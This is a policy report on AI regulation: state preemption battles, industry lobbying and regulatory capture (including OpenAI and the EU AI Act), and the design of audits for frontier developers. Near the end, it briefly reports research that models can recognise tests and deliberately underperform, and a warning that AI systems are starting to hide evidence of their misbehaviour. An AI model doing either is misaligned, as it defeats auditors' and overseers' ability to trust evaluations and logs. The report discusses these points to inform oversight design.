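The administration also opposed a bill from its own party. Utah's HB 286, written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots that children might use, child protection plans. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable".

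The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%.

The letter is strong evidence of what the White House wanted, but little evidence of what any company wanted. A company might have asked for it, but officials already committed to a national standard had their own reason to write it. The same is true of the executive order. The companies' positions are clearer when they are stated publicly. Two of their trade groups, for example, backed the June 2026 draft bill, which included a three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers, from 42 states, who signed a letter opposing the freeze.

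CCIA also fought individual state bills. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### The argument about conflicting rules

The industry has a good case for a single standard. A developer trains one model, offers it throughout the country, and can't cheaply train another version for Utah. The strictest state may therefore set the rule for everyone, including voters who had no say in it.

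Developers can't always obey the strictest rule, either. Suppose one state made them keep users' conversations for two years so that investigators could study incidents, and another made them delete conversations after 30 days to protect privacy. A developer would have to work out where each user was and run two systems. Rules that don't conflict can still be expensive. If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit every year, a developer with $200 million in annual revenue would spend $40 million, a fifth of its revenue, on audits. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons that a state regulator would struggle to obtain.

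These are arguments for a federal standard, and the 2025 moratorium did not include one. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years whether or not Congress passed anything to replace them. Once companies had that protection, they would have had much less reason to support a federal law. State laws give legislators something to bargain with, so it matters whether the standard or the preemption comes first.

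The frontier laws passed so far are also fairly compatible. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline elsewhere. Congress could resolve real conflicts by overriding a state rule only where a company cannot obey both that rule and another law. It could also let one audit satisfy several states.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

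Federal taxes take roughly 17% of US output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output. The estimate is right only if state AI laws would otherwise reduce output by that much. If the laws slowed AI adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, and the revenue effect shrank in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion. If they didn't slow adoption at all, it would be $39 billion.

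Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. Very few of those regulate frontier developers, so even a correct estimate for all state AI laws would be little help in working out the cost of frontier audits. An increase in tax revenue is also an incomplete measure of public benefit, because it leaves out any harm the state laws would have prevented.

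### What the Democratic majorities change

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A federal ceiling on state rules now looks unlikely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a ceiling would need 16 Democratic votes even if all 44 Republicans supported it. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing and audit bill with a federal floor. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor too.

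Democrats can't pass a floor alone either. They would need four Republican senators and President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. If neither party gives way, the state laws remain in force and companies still face the patchwork of rules they complain about. More states may add to it, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments. Whichever party controls Congress, the Justice Department can still challenge state laws in court under the executive order.

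This gives companies more reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for some preemption than they had in 2025, when they could hope to get preemption without conceding anything. It also gives them a reason to wait for a friendlier Congress.

### What the spending bought

The spending has not secured federal preemption. The Senate rejected the moratorium a month before Leading the Future began, so the network's money could not have affected that vote. But its donors' position did not improve after it had spent at least $54 million. Some of the politicians it helped don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails".

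Several donors seem to have reached a similar judgement. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who had ruled out donating himself, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First has somewhat more evidence that its spending mattered. Foushee won her primary narrowly, so the group's $1.6 million may have made the difference, though a close result has many causes. She has since promised federal transparency and technical standards for AI. Wiener and Rutinel will bring experience of writing AI laws to the House, but they held their views on AI long before Public First supported them.

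Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending by blocking bills. A federal law must pass both houses and avoid a veto, so an opponent needs to win at only one stage, and friendly members of Congress can ask for weaker duties before a bill reaches a vote. The network's spokesman has already pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million unspent and plans to continue in 2028.

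## Telling regulatory capture from persuasion

When a company asks for a weaker rule and legislators then weaken it, the company may have pressured them or convinced them with a good argument. The legislators may also have planned the change before anyone asked. An adviser needs to know which happened, because legislators may need to restore the rule if they gave in to pressure, but should keep the change if it corrected a mistake.

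*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. On this definition, companies can capture policy by getting either rules that are too weak or the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler described.

It is hard to prove that lobbying caused a rule change. A company's letter followed by an amendment can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how likely legislators were to make the change anyway. Suppose they had a 60% chance of narrowing a rule if the company stayed silent and an 80% chance if it lobbied. If lobbying never makes narrowing less likely, three-quarters of the rules narrowed after lobbying (60 out of every 80) would have been narrowed anyway. If the chance without lobbying was only 10%, lobbying would account for seven-eighths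 of the changes.

### A test in five steps

1. **Document the request.** Find the letter, meeting record or proposed wording. A general complaint about overregulation is too vague to match to an amendment.
2. **Compare the dates.** A company can't have caused a change that legislators had already drafted when it wrote to them. Check what else happened between the request and the change.
3. **Look for others who asked for the same thing.** If universities or governments also wanted the change, it is harder to credit the company with it.
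4. **Ask whether the change serves the public.** Judge the argument as if somebody with nothing to gain had made it.
5. **Look for requests that failed.** A company that won all three of its known requests looks powerful until someone finds 12 others that legislators rejected.

Regulatory capture is most likely when a company requested a specific policy change before it was made, the change had little support outside the industry, and it left the public worse off.

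### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It turned to binding rules partly because some companies wanted legal certainty, according to an introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Act's formal name. The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire.

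In April 2022, a draft report in the European Parliament proposed treating many text and image generators as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The next month, France, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed extending the Act to general-purpose AI. OpenAI's main product at the time was GPT-3, a language model that customers could use for many different tasks.

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper of detailed requests, some with replacement wording. OpenAI told TIME that European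 policymakers had asked for its views.

The table compares the four main requests in OpenAI's paper with the law enacted in June 2024. Perrigo compared them with the version Parliament approved in June 2023, which legislators still had to negotiate with the member states.

| OpenAI's request | Enacted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt providers of general-purpose systems if they rule out high-risk uses, assess misuse regularly and take reasonable steps against it | No such exemption, but general-purpose models have separate duties and are not high-risk by default | Partly granted |
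| Do not treat text and image generators as high-risk because their output could pass for human work or real events; rely on labelling | Generators are not on the high-risk list for this reason, and labelling rules apply | Granted |
| Do not require a new official assessment after changes that improve safety | No general exemption for safety changes, though changes planned in the original assessment are allowed | Mostly refused |
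| In education and employment, cover only uses that materially affect people's opportunities | Systems that do not materially influence decisions can be exempt, unless they profile people | Largely granted |

OpenAI made its requests before Parliament's vote and the final law, so the dates are consistent with influence. But its September paper can't have prompted the proposal to let the Commission remove systems from the high-risk list, which OpenAI welcomed. The Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, had already proposed this in July 2022.

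OpenAI released ChatGPT between the publication of its paper and Parliament's vote. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Their surprise could explain why Parliament added a separate category for powerful general-purpose models. It explains less convincingly why Parliament took text generators off the high-risk list, since having just seen what these systems could do gave legislators more reason to be strict.

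Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In September 2022, at least ten associations signed BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper calling for an approach that addressed high-risk uses and supported innovation. Member states' representatives were reluctant to impose duties on frontier developers from the outset, according to CSIS. OpenAI, which had not yet released ChatGPT, may have added little to what officials were already hearing.

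Some of OpenAI's arguments were good. For example, it was right that the French proposal would discourage providers from looking for misuse. Under the proposal, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. Suppose two providers sell the same model and ban its use for rejecting job applicants. If one investigates and finds customers breaking the ban, it loses its exemption, while the other keeps its exemption because it never looked.

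Its solution was also convenient for OpenAI. Providers would have assessed themselves, and could have kept the exemption despite continued misuse if their countermeasures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now summarised the company's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. His criticism is a little unfair, because the proposed exemption would have made regular assessments and countermeasures legal conditions.

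OpenAI's other requests also varied in quality. Letting AI draft a job advertisement that a person then edits seems unlikely to do much harm, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for narrowing the employment category. Its case for exempting safety changes was weaker. The exemption would have allowed urgent fixes without delay, but the provider would have decided for itself whether a change was safe. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that, as a general-purpose provider, it might not need these assessments at all.

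The closest thing to pressure came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning, and Perrigo does not connect it to any particular amendment.

OpenAI lobbied for weaker rules and got much of what it wanted, but the evidence does not establish regulatory capture. Larger companies and some governments wanted similar changes, some of the changes improved the law, and legislators mostly refused one request. Legislators also required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. If those requirements prove too weak, the decision not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default will look much more like capture.

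### What experts say about industry influence

Most studies of industry influence on AI policy cover many decisions at once, so they can't trace each request in this way. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

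| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious people and firms | 7 |
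| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Interviewees mainly feared weak rules or no rules, not strict rules that would protect the leading companies.

These counts reflect expert opinion. Experts in 15 interviews identified agenda-setting after seeing it on a list, which doesn't show that it works better than lobbying or how often it changes a law. The researchers found the experts through membership lists, web searches and referrals, so a different sample might have given a different order.

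The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so someone who mainly wants to prevent harm and someone who mainly wants innovation could disagree about whether the same law was against the public interest. The interviews are more useful for deciding where to look. An adviser who reads only companies' letters about bills would miss agenda-setting, which can keep a proposal from reaching a bill.

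Counts of lobbyists and meetings are more objective, but they measure access, not influence. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. For Europe, their sources on how companies fought the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models include Corporate Europe Observatory. This group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, so it has a reason to emphasise figures that make that influence look large.

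Suppose officials drafting a rule held 100 meetings, 80 of them with companies. The companies would have far more opportunities to persuade officials than anyone else. But they would also have to follow the rule, and would know things about their models that officials needed to learn. To find out whether the meetings affected the rule, an adviser would have to see what the companies requested and whether the text changed afterwards.

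### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies usually invite public comments before issuing a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing very short submissions, duplicates and some other material. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on hand-labelled comments.

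The public comments gave little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

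Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work either. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a pattern for further study.

A citation count is an imperfect measure of information. A developer could give a regulator unpublished test results for its own model without citing anything, and those results might matter more than 20 journal articles. The business category also included companies of every kind, not only AI developers. The study could not measure whether comments changed the rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation.

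Even an agency's reference to a company's comment is poor evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their data don't include private lobbying. A similar study in Europe would have missed OpenAI's 2022 paper, because the company sent it directly to officials.

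### Safety measures as an argument against regulation

Companies can also influence the law through the safety measures they develop. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines privacy technologies, model evaluations and methods for controlling AI behaviour, which companies present as answers to public concerns. The paper argues that these measures also work as "mechanisms of legal influence". In Tran and colleagues' summary, technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

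OpenAI's paper fits this description. The company listed its safeguards, called its approach "industry-leading" and argued against rules that would classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. A safeguard can protect the public and also give the company that adopted it an argument against regulation. Yew and Judge interpret what such measures do but don't estimate how often they weaken a law.

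An adviser can ask whether the company would accept a legal duty to keep the safeguard. OpenAI passed this test on labelling by suggesting that the Act could require providers to watermark content or be able to identify their own output. If legislators had relied on its voluntary practice instead, OpenAI could have stopped labelling at any time.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), took a broader approach and searched news articles about major global AI events for signs of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source of examples but a poor guide to how often companies succeed, since journalists have little reason to report company requests that officials ignored.

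### Why modest state bills passed

CSIS found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while bills close to what developers already did became law. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires this. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. CSIS's comparison supports at least three explanations for this pattern, including capture.

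Industry opposition is the most obvious explanation for why New York dropped its proposed audits. CSIS reports that they met "fierce opposition" before legislators removed them. The timing strengthens this explanation, because legislators removed the audits by June 2025, before California had passed S.B. 53 without audits, so they can't have been copying California's law.

Copying explains some of the later changes. CSIS suggests that other states adopted S.B. 53's terms once it had become the benchmark. New York narrowed its law by adopting California's $500 million revenue threshold. But it also followed California in lowering its definition of a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 and adding the risk of losing control of a model. Those two changes broadened the law, so developers are unlikely to have lobbied for them.

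A third possibility is that laws and company practices came from the same advice. Many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies took part in the debates in California, New York and Brussels. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported S.B. 1047 and then led the EU code of practice's working group on reducing technical risks. If researchers recommend a test, developers may adopt it before legislators require it. The law will then match company practice even if no company asked for the requirement.

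Developers' opposition to audits does not always succeed. Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. CSIS compared only six state bills, too few to estimate how much each explanation contributed. An adviser studying any one provision would need to find out when it was dropped and who had objected to it.

### Mistakes in both directions

Counting every industry win as capture would treat OpenAI's sound objection to the French proposal as an abuse and discourage officials from consulting the people who know most about the models. A light law isn't proof of capture either. Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather enough knowledge to write detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, and that agencies struggle to update rules once they exist. A legislator who agrees with him might vote for a light law without being lobbied.

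Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, particularly those from companies that seem to benefit from them. A company that wants no new rules can claim that any proposal favours its larger competitors.

A company's public support for regulation doesn't prove its sincerity either. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had privately sent European officials a paper asking them to narrow their rules. These positions are compatible, because GPT-3, which the paper discussed, was much less capable than the systems Altman wanted to license, but anyone who had heard only his testimony would have been surprised by the paper. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar complaint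 about S.B. 1047, which large parts of the industry fought after the federal government had let industry expertise lead its approach to AI.

Ball, who is sceptical of central AI regulators, notes that capture can happen without corruption. Officials may come to see a problem as developers do because developers give them most of their information.

A lack of documents is also weak evidence that industry played no part. OpenAI's paper became public nine months after the company sent it, and only because TIME requested it. California's records still don't show who wanted the audits removed from S.B. 53. In such a case, an adviser should say the cause is unknown and ask the legislators and companies involved for their correspondence.

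## Designing audits when a few firms hold the compute and the expertise

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and five developers train most of the leading American models. Auditors have few places to inspect, but also few experts to hire and few companies to compare.

### What concentration makes easier and harder

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for a little over three months. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that, so the job would need about 2.9 million chip-days. With cooling, the 30,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. Chip suppliers, builders and the electricity company would all know about the site.

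But knowing where the chips are doesn't tell an inspector what a developer is using them for. This training run would have taken less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so a large developer's run could go unnoticed among its ordinary work even if nobody tried to hide it.

Oversight is easier to staff when only a few companies need auditing. An agency with 30 inspectors could station six at each of five developers, but if it had 500 companies to watch, each inspector would have to cover about 17.

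Having only a few clients is a problem for private auditors because it gives them much more reason to avoid upsetting any of them. An auditor with five clients that pay equal fees would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left, whereas an auditor with 100 such clients would lose 1%.

Expertise is scarce too. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, while developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. Many of the people who can test frontier models learned to do so at the companies they now check. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre it grew out of. A government would struggle to find skilled evaluators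 with no former colleagues among the developers, though METR's links to OpenAI don't show that it is biased. Evaluators may also have to run their tests on the developer's servers, which lets the developer limit how much they test.

When there are only a few firms to compare, a regulator has a harder time telling good performance from bad. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer showed how a regulator that doesn't know a local monopoly's true costs can set its price from the costs of similar firms elsewhere. The firm then can't raise its price by wasting money or exaggerating its costs. A regulator could compare AI developers' safety efforts the same way, using the share of compute each devotes to testing. Among 100 developers, one that used 2% while the rest used 10% would stand out. But five developers that watch one another closely could all drift from 10% to 2%,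 and each would still look normal compared with the others.

An evaluator that depends on companies' cooperation may also avoid comparing them. In its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". That may have been a reasonable concession in exchange for access, but a regulator with a legal right to the same information could publish the comparison.

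### Which developers to cover

Every threshold measures something a company can change. A compute threshold is easy to state, but developers can stay below it by training for less time and running the finished model for longer on each answer. They can also train a small model on the answers of another company's larger one, or divide the training into stages and argue that each stage produced a separate model. A rule can add the stages together, but inspectors would need the training records to enforce it. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

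Whether a training run meets a cost threshold can depend on who sets the price of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run described above would cost about $140 million. A cloud company that owned part of the developer might charge only $1, bringing the cost down to $70 million, below the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed S.B. 1047. The bill guarded against this by counting computing at average market prices.

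A revenue threshold would exempt a laboratory that sells nothing, even if it trained a powerful model and used it to speed up its own research. If the laboratory used the model only internally, no customers would be there to notice if something went wrong. A spending threshold would cover it, unless the law also required a minimum revenue. A company could also avoid a revenue threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary with few sales, so the law should count the revenue of the whole group.

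The alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an approach from banking, where regulators impose stricter requirements on banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. A similar tier of "systemically important" AI institutions would include laboratories with exceptional capabilities, a large share of compute or many businesses that depend on them. The safeguards required of each company would grow with its overall footprint, so it would gain little by relabelling or splitting a model.

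Mehta would also score individual models by the harm they could spread. The score is C × A × R, where C is the effective compute used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. A model with an A of 0.8 that runs in isolation, with an R of 0.01, would have a score of only 0.8% of its compute, although its owner could connect it to the internet the next day. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for very capable models and recalculates the score whenever a model's reach changes. With a minimum of 0.1, this model's score would rise to 8% of its compute.

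Company-wide rules are vulnerable to lobbying, because officials must decide which companies are important enough to cover. Mehta notes that the American council that designates systemically important financial firms tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. Legislators can reduce this risk by automatically covering any company that spends more than a set amount on computing, and by letting officials add other companies but not remove any. The agency would also need the power to cover a single dangerous model from a small developer. Regulating whole companies is more practical in a concentrated industry, since the rules apply to only a handful of companies.

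### Cloud companies as a second source

An auditor who gets all its information from the developer can't easily tell what the developer has left out. If the developer rents its hardware, the cloud company could give the auditor a second set of figures.

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and in which data centre, because they bill for them. They can't readily see how customers train models, as trade associations objected in 2024. Suppose a developer declares 70 million chip-hours of training in a year, and its cloud companies report that it rented 200 million on large connected clusters. The other 130 million may have gone to experiments or to answering customers' questions. The inspector can't tell which from these figures, but can ask the developer to account for the difference.

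This would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't receive an equivalent bill for the hardware they own. For those three, inspectors would have to rely on chip purchases, electricity use and internal records. Purchase records would be less useful for the chips Google designs itself.

The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it, so neither would be eager to cause it trouble. Google also competes with Anthropic and shouldn't learn more about its training than it already does as a supplier. Requiring every cloud company to send the same few figures directly to the agency each month would reduce both problems. No cloud company would then have to decide whether a customer looked suspicious, and the agency could add up the figures for a developer that split its work among several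 suppliers. Figures that matched the developer's declaration exactly every month would be a warning sign, because two independent sets of records normally differ a little.

This kind of reporting differs from the identity checks proposed for foreign customers, because everyone already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules already had safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

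*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt despite these safeguards. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up at least part of their results.

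The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants to continue under the old system and made three changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

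In the second year, the researchers made a fourth change by paying auditors more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of those readings fell just inside it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

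Duflo and colleagues found that the audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors. Because they introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't separate the individual effects. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts clients even when someone repeats the readings. An auditor can keep the higher fee and also accept a bribe if nobody repeats the readings.

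Under the old system, rotating auditors and threatening to ban them did not make them honest. For AI, forbidding developers from paying for a particular finding, as the FRONTIER Act does, would not be enough either, because an auditor could still go easy on a developer to win the next contract. Paying auditors from a central fund, financed by a fee on developers, would remove that motive if the agency also assigned the auditors.

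Frontier AI has fewer auditors than Gujarat's pollution audits, in which 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test frontier models, assigning them at random would still give a developer its favourite a third of the time. Model tests are also harder to repeat than pollution readings, because two competent teams may use different methods and get different results. An agency would have to record each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

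If five developers are each audited once a year, repeating 20% of the audits would cover only one developer. Repeating individual tests would be better. If each audit had 40 tests, a second team could repeat 40 of the 200 and cover every developer each year.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with access only to the public version of a model can find out what an ordinary customer could do with it. The auditor needs a version without the safeguards to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The auditor also needs training and testing records, and private conversations with the staff who did the work, to check whether the developer carried out the tests it promised.

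Mehta writes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get less access than a company's own testers, and suggests weighting hours of testing to reflect this. An hour counts in full if the tester can examine the model's weights and internal workings, as 0.7 if the tester can retrain it, as 0.4 with a high-volume connection and as 0.2 with an ordinary customer's connection. A second factor adjusts for the tester's independence. A simple total of hours can therefore be very misleading, though Mehta calls the access figures illustrative.

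Suppose a developer advertises 1,000 hours of testing, of which its own staff did 500 with full access and outsiders did 500 with an ordinary connection. If the hours are weighted for independence (0.4 for staff, 1 for outsiders) and for access (1 for full access, 0.2 for an ordinary connection), the total is 200 + 100 = 300 weighted hours. Giving the outsiders full access would raise it to 700 without any extra testing. A developer could still inflate the total by having testers repeat the same attacks, so Mehta suggests discounting repeated work.

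Auditors also need access to unreleased models. Companies often use their most capable models internally first, and Mehta considers internal use one of the least regulated parts of the industry. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous earlier.

Research cited by Mehta has shown that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. An auditor can look for this by comparing test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. But those records may be unreliable too. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what these systems do as carefully as other critical security systems.

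Developers have good reason to object to deep access, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an auditor holding a copy of a frontier model would attract far more determined attackers. One solution is to have auditors work on the developer's premises, but the developer can then see which files they open. Auditors should therefore open some files at random to avoid revealing what they suspect.

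### Private regulators and how to pay them

Hadfield and Clark propose going further than assigning auditors, by creating a market of private regulators. A government would decide what it wanted to achieve, such as high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons, and license organisations that could show their methods achieved it. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could test its models, set requirements and, with the government's authorisation, impose fines. Developers could choose and switch regulators.

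Hadfield and Clark designed their proposal to solve two problems. Governments can't write technical requirements fast enough, and industry standards bodies don't answer to voters when they make decisions about values. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to attract money and engineers that a public agency couldn't. Clark works at Anthropic, which could choose its regulator under the scheme. The two first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed, but Clark was then at OpenAI, which would have had the same advantage.

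Letting developers choose their own regulator brings back the problem in Gujarat, where plants had good reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by testing the private regulators and withdrawing licences from bad ones. They acknowledge that the threat of withdrawal is realistic only if there is enough business to support several regulators.

Five leading developers may not provide enough business for a market of licensed regulators. Suppose four regulators share them, so that one has two clients. If the government withdrew that regulator's licence, two of the five developers would suddenly need a replacement that already understood their systems, so officials might well let a poor regulator continue. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a global market would support more regulators. It probably would for products such as facial recognition,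 which many companies sell, but it would help less with frontier models, because the same few developers supply most countries.

Judging regulators by results is also difficult when the worst results are rare. In the earlier example, a safety measure halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, that raises a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 95%. The government can therefore infer almost nothing from ten years without a disaster about whether a regulator insisted on the measure.

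A government could instead plant problems for regulators to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, officials could prepare ten models with hidden flaws and send them to a regulator for testing. If the regulator found the flaws in six of them, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, though ten models are too few for a precise figure.

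The way the government pays regulators also affects how thoroughly they test companies. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model this mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*, where each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing. In their main example, good testing costs 1 unit and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while poor testing costs nothing and catches none. Companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

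Suppose the government pays a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator catches none and loses the 1 unit it spent on becoming good. A bad regulator also catches none, but it has spent nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator 1.2 units upfront and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. A regulator that tests well keeps the payment because its companies behave, and it earns 0.2 after costs. One that tests poorly loses the payment because its companies misbehave, and it earns nothing, which makes good testing the better choice.

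The scheme works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. In that case, a good regulator's expected payment is only 1.2 × 0.6² = 0.43 units, which is less than good testing costs. The 1.2-unit payment would have to rise above about 2.8 units to make good testing worthwhile. The government might therefore have to pay more at the start, when companies don't yet take the regulators seriously.

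The bigger difficulty is that the government still has to monitor developers itself to discover what regulators miss. The model also has 50 AI companies that learn by imitating one another, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan further ahead. For example, a company could cooperate with its long-standing regulator to hide problems from the government.

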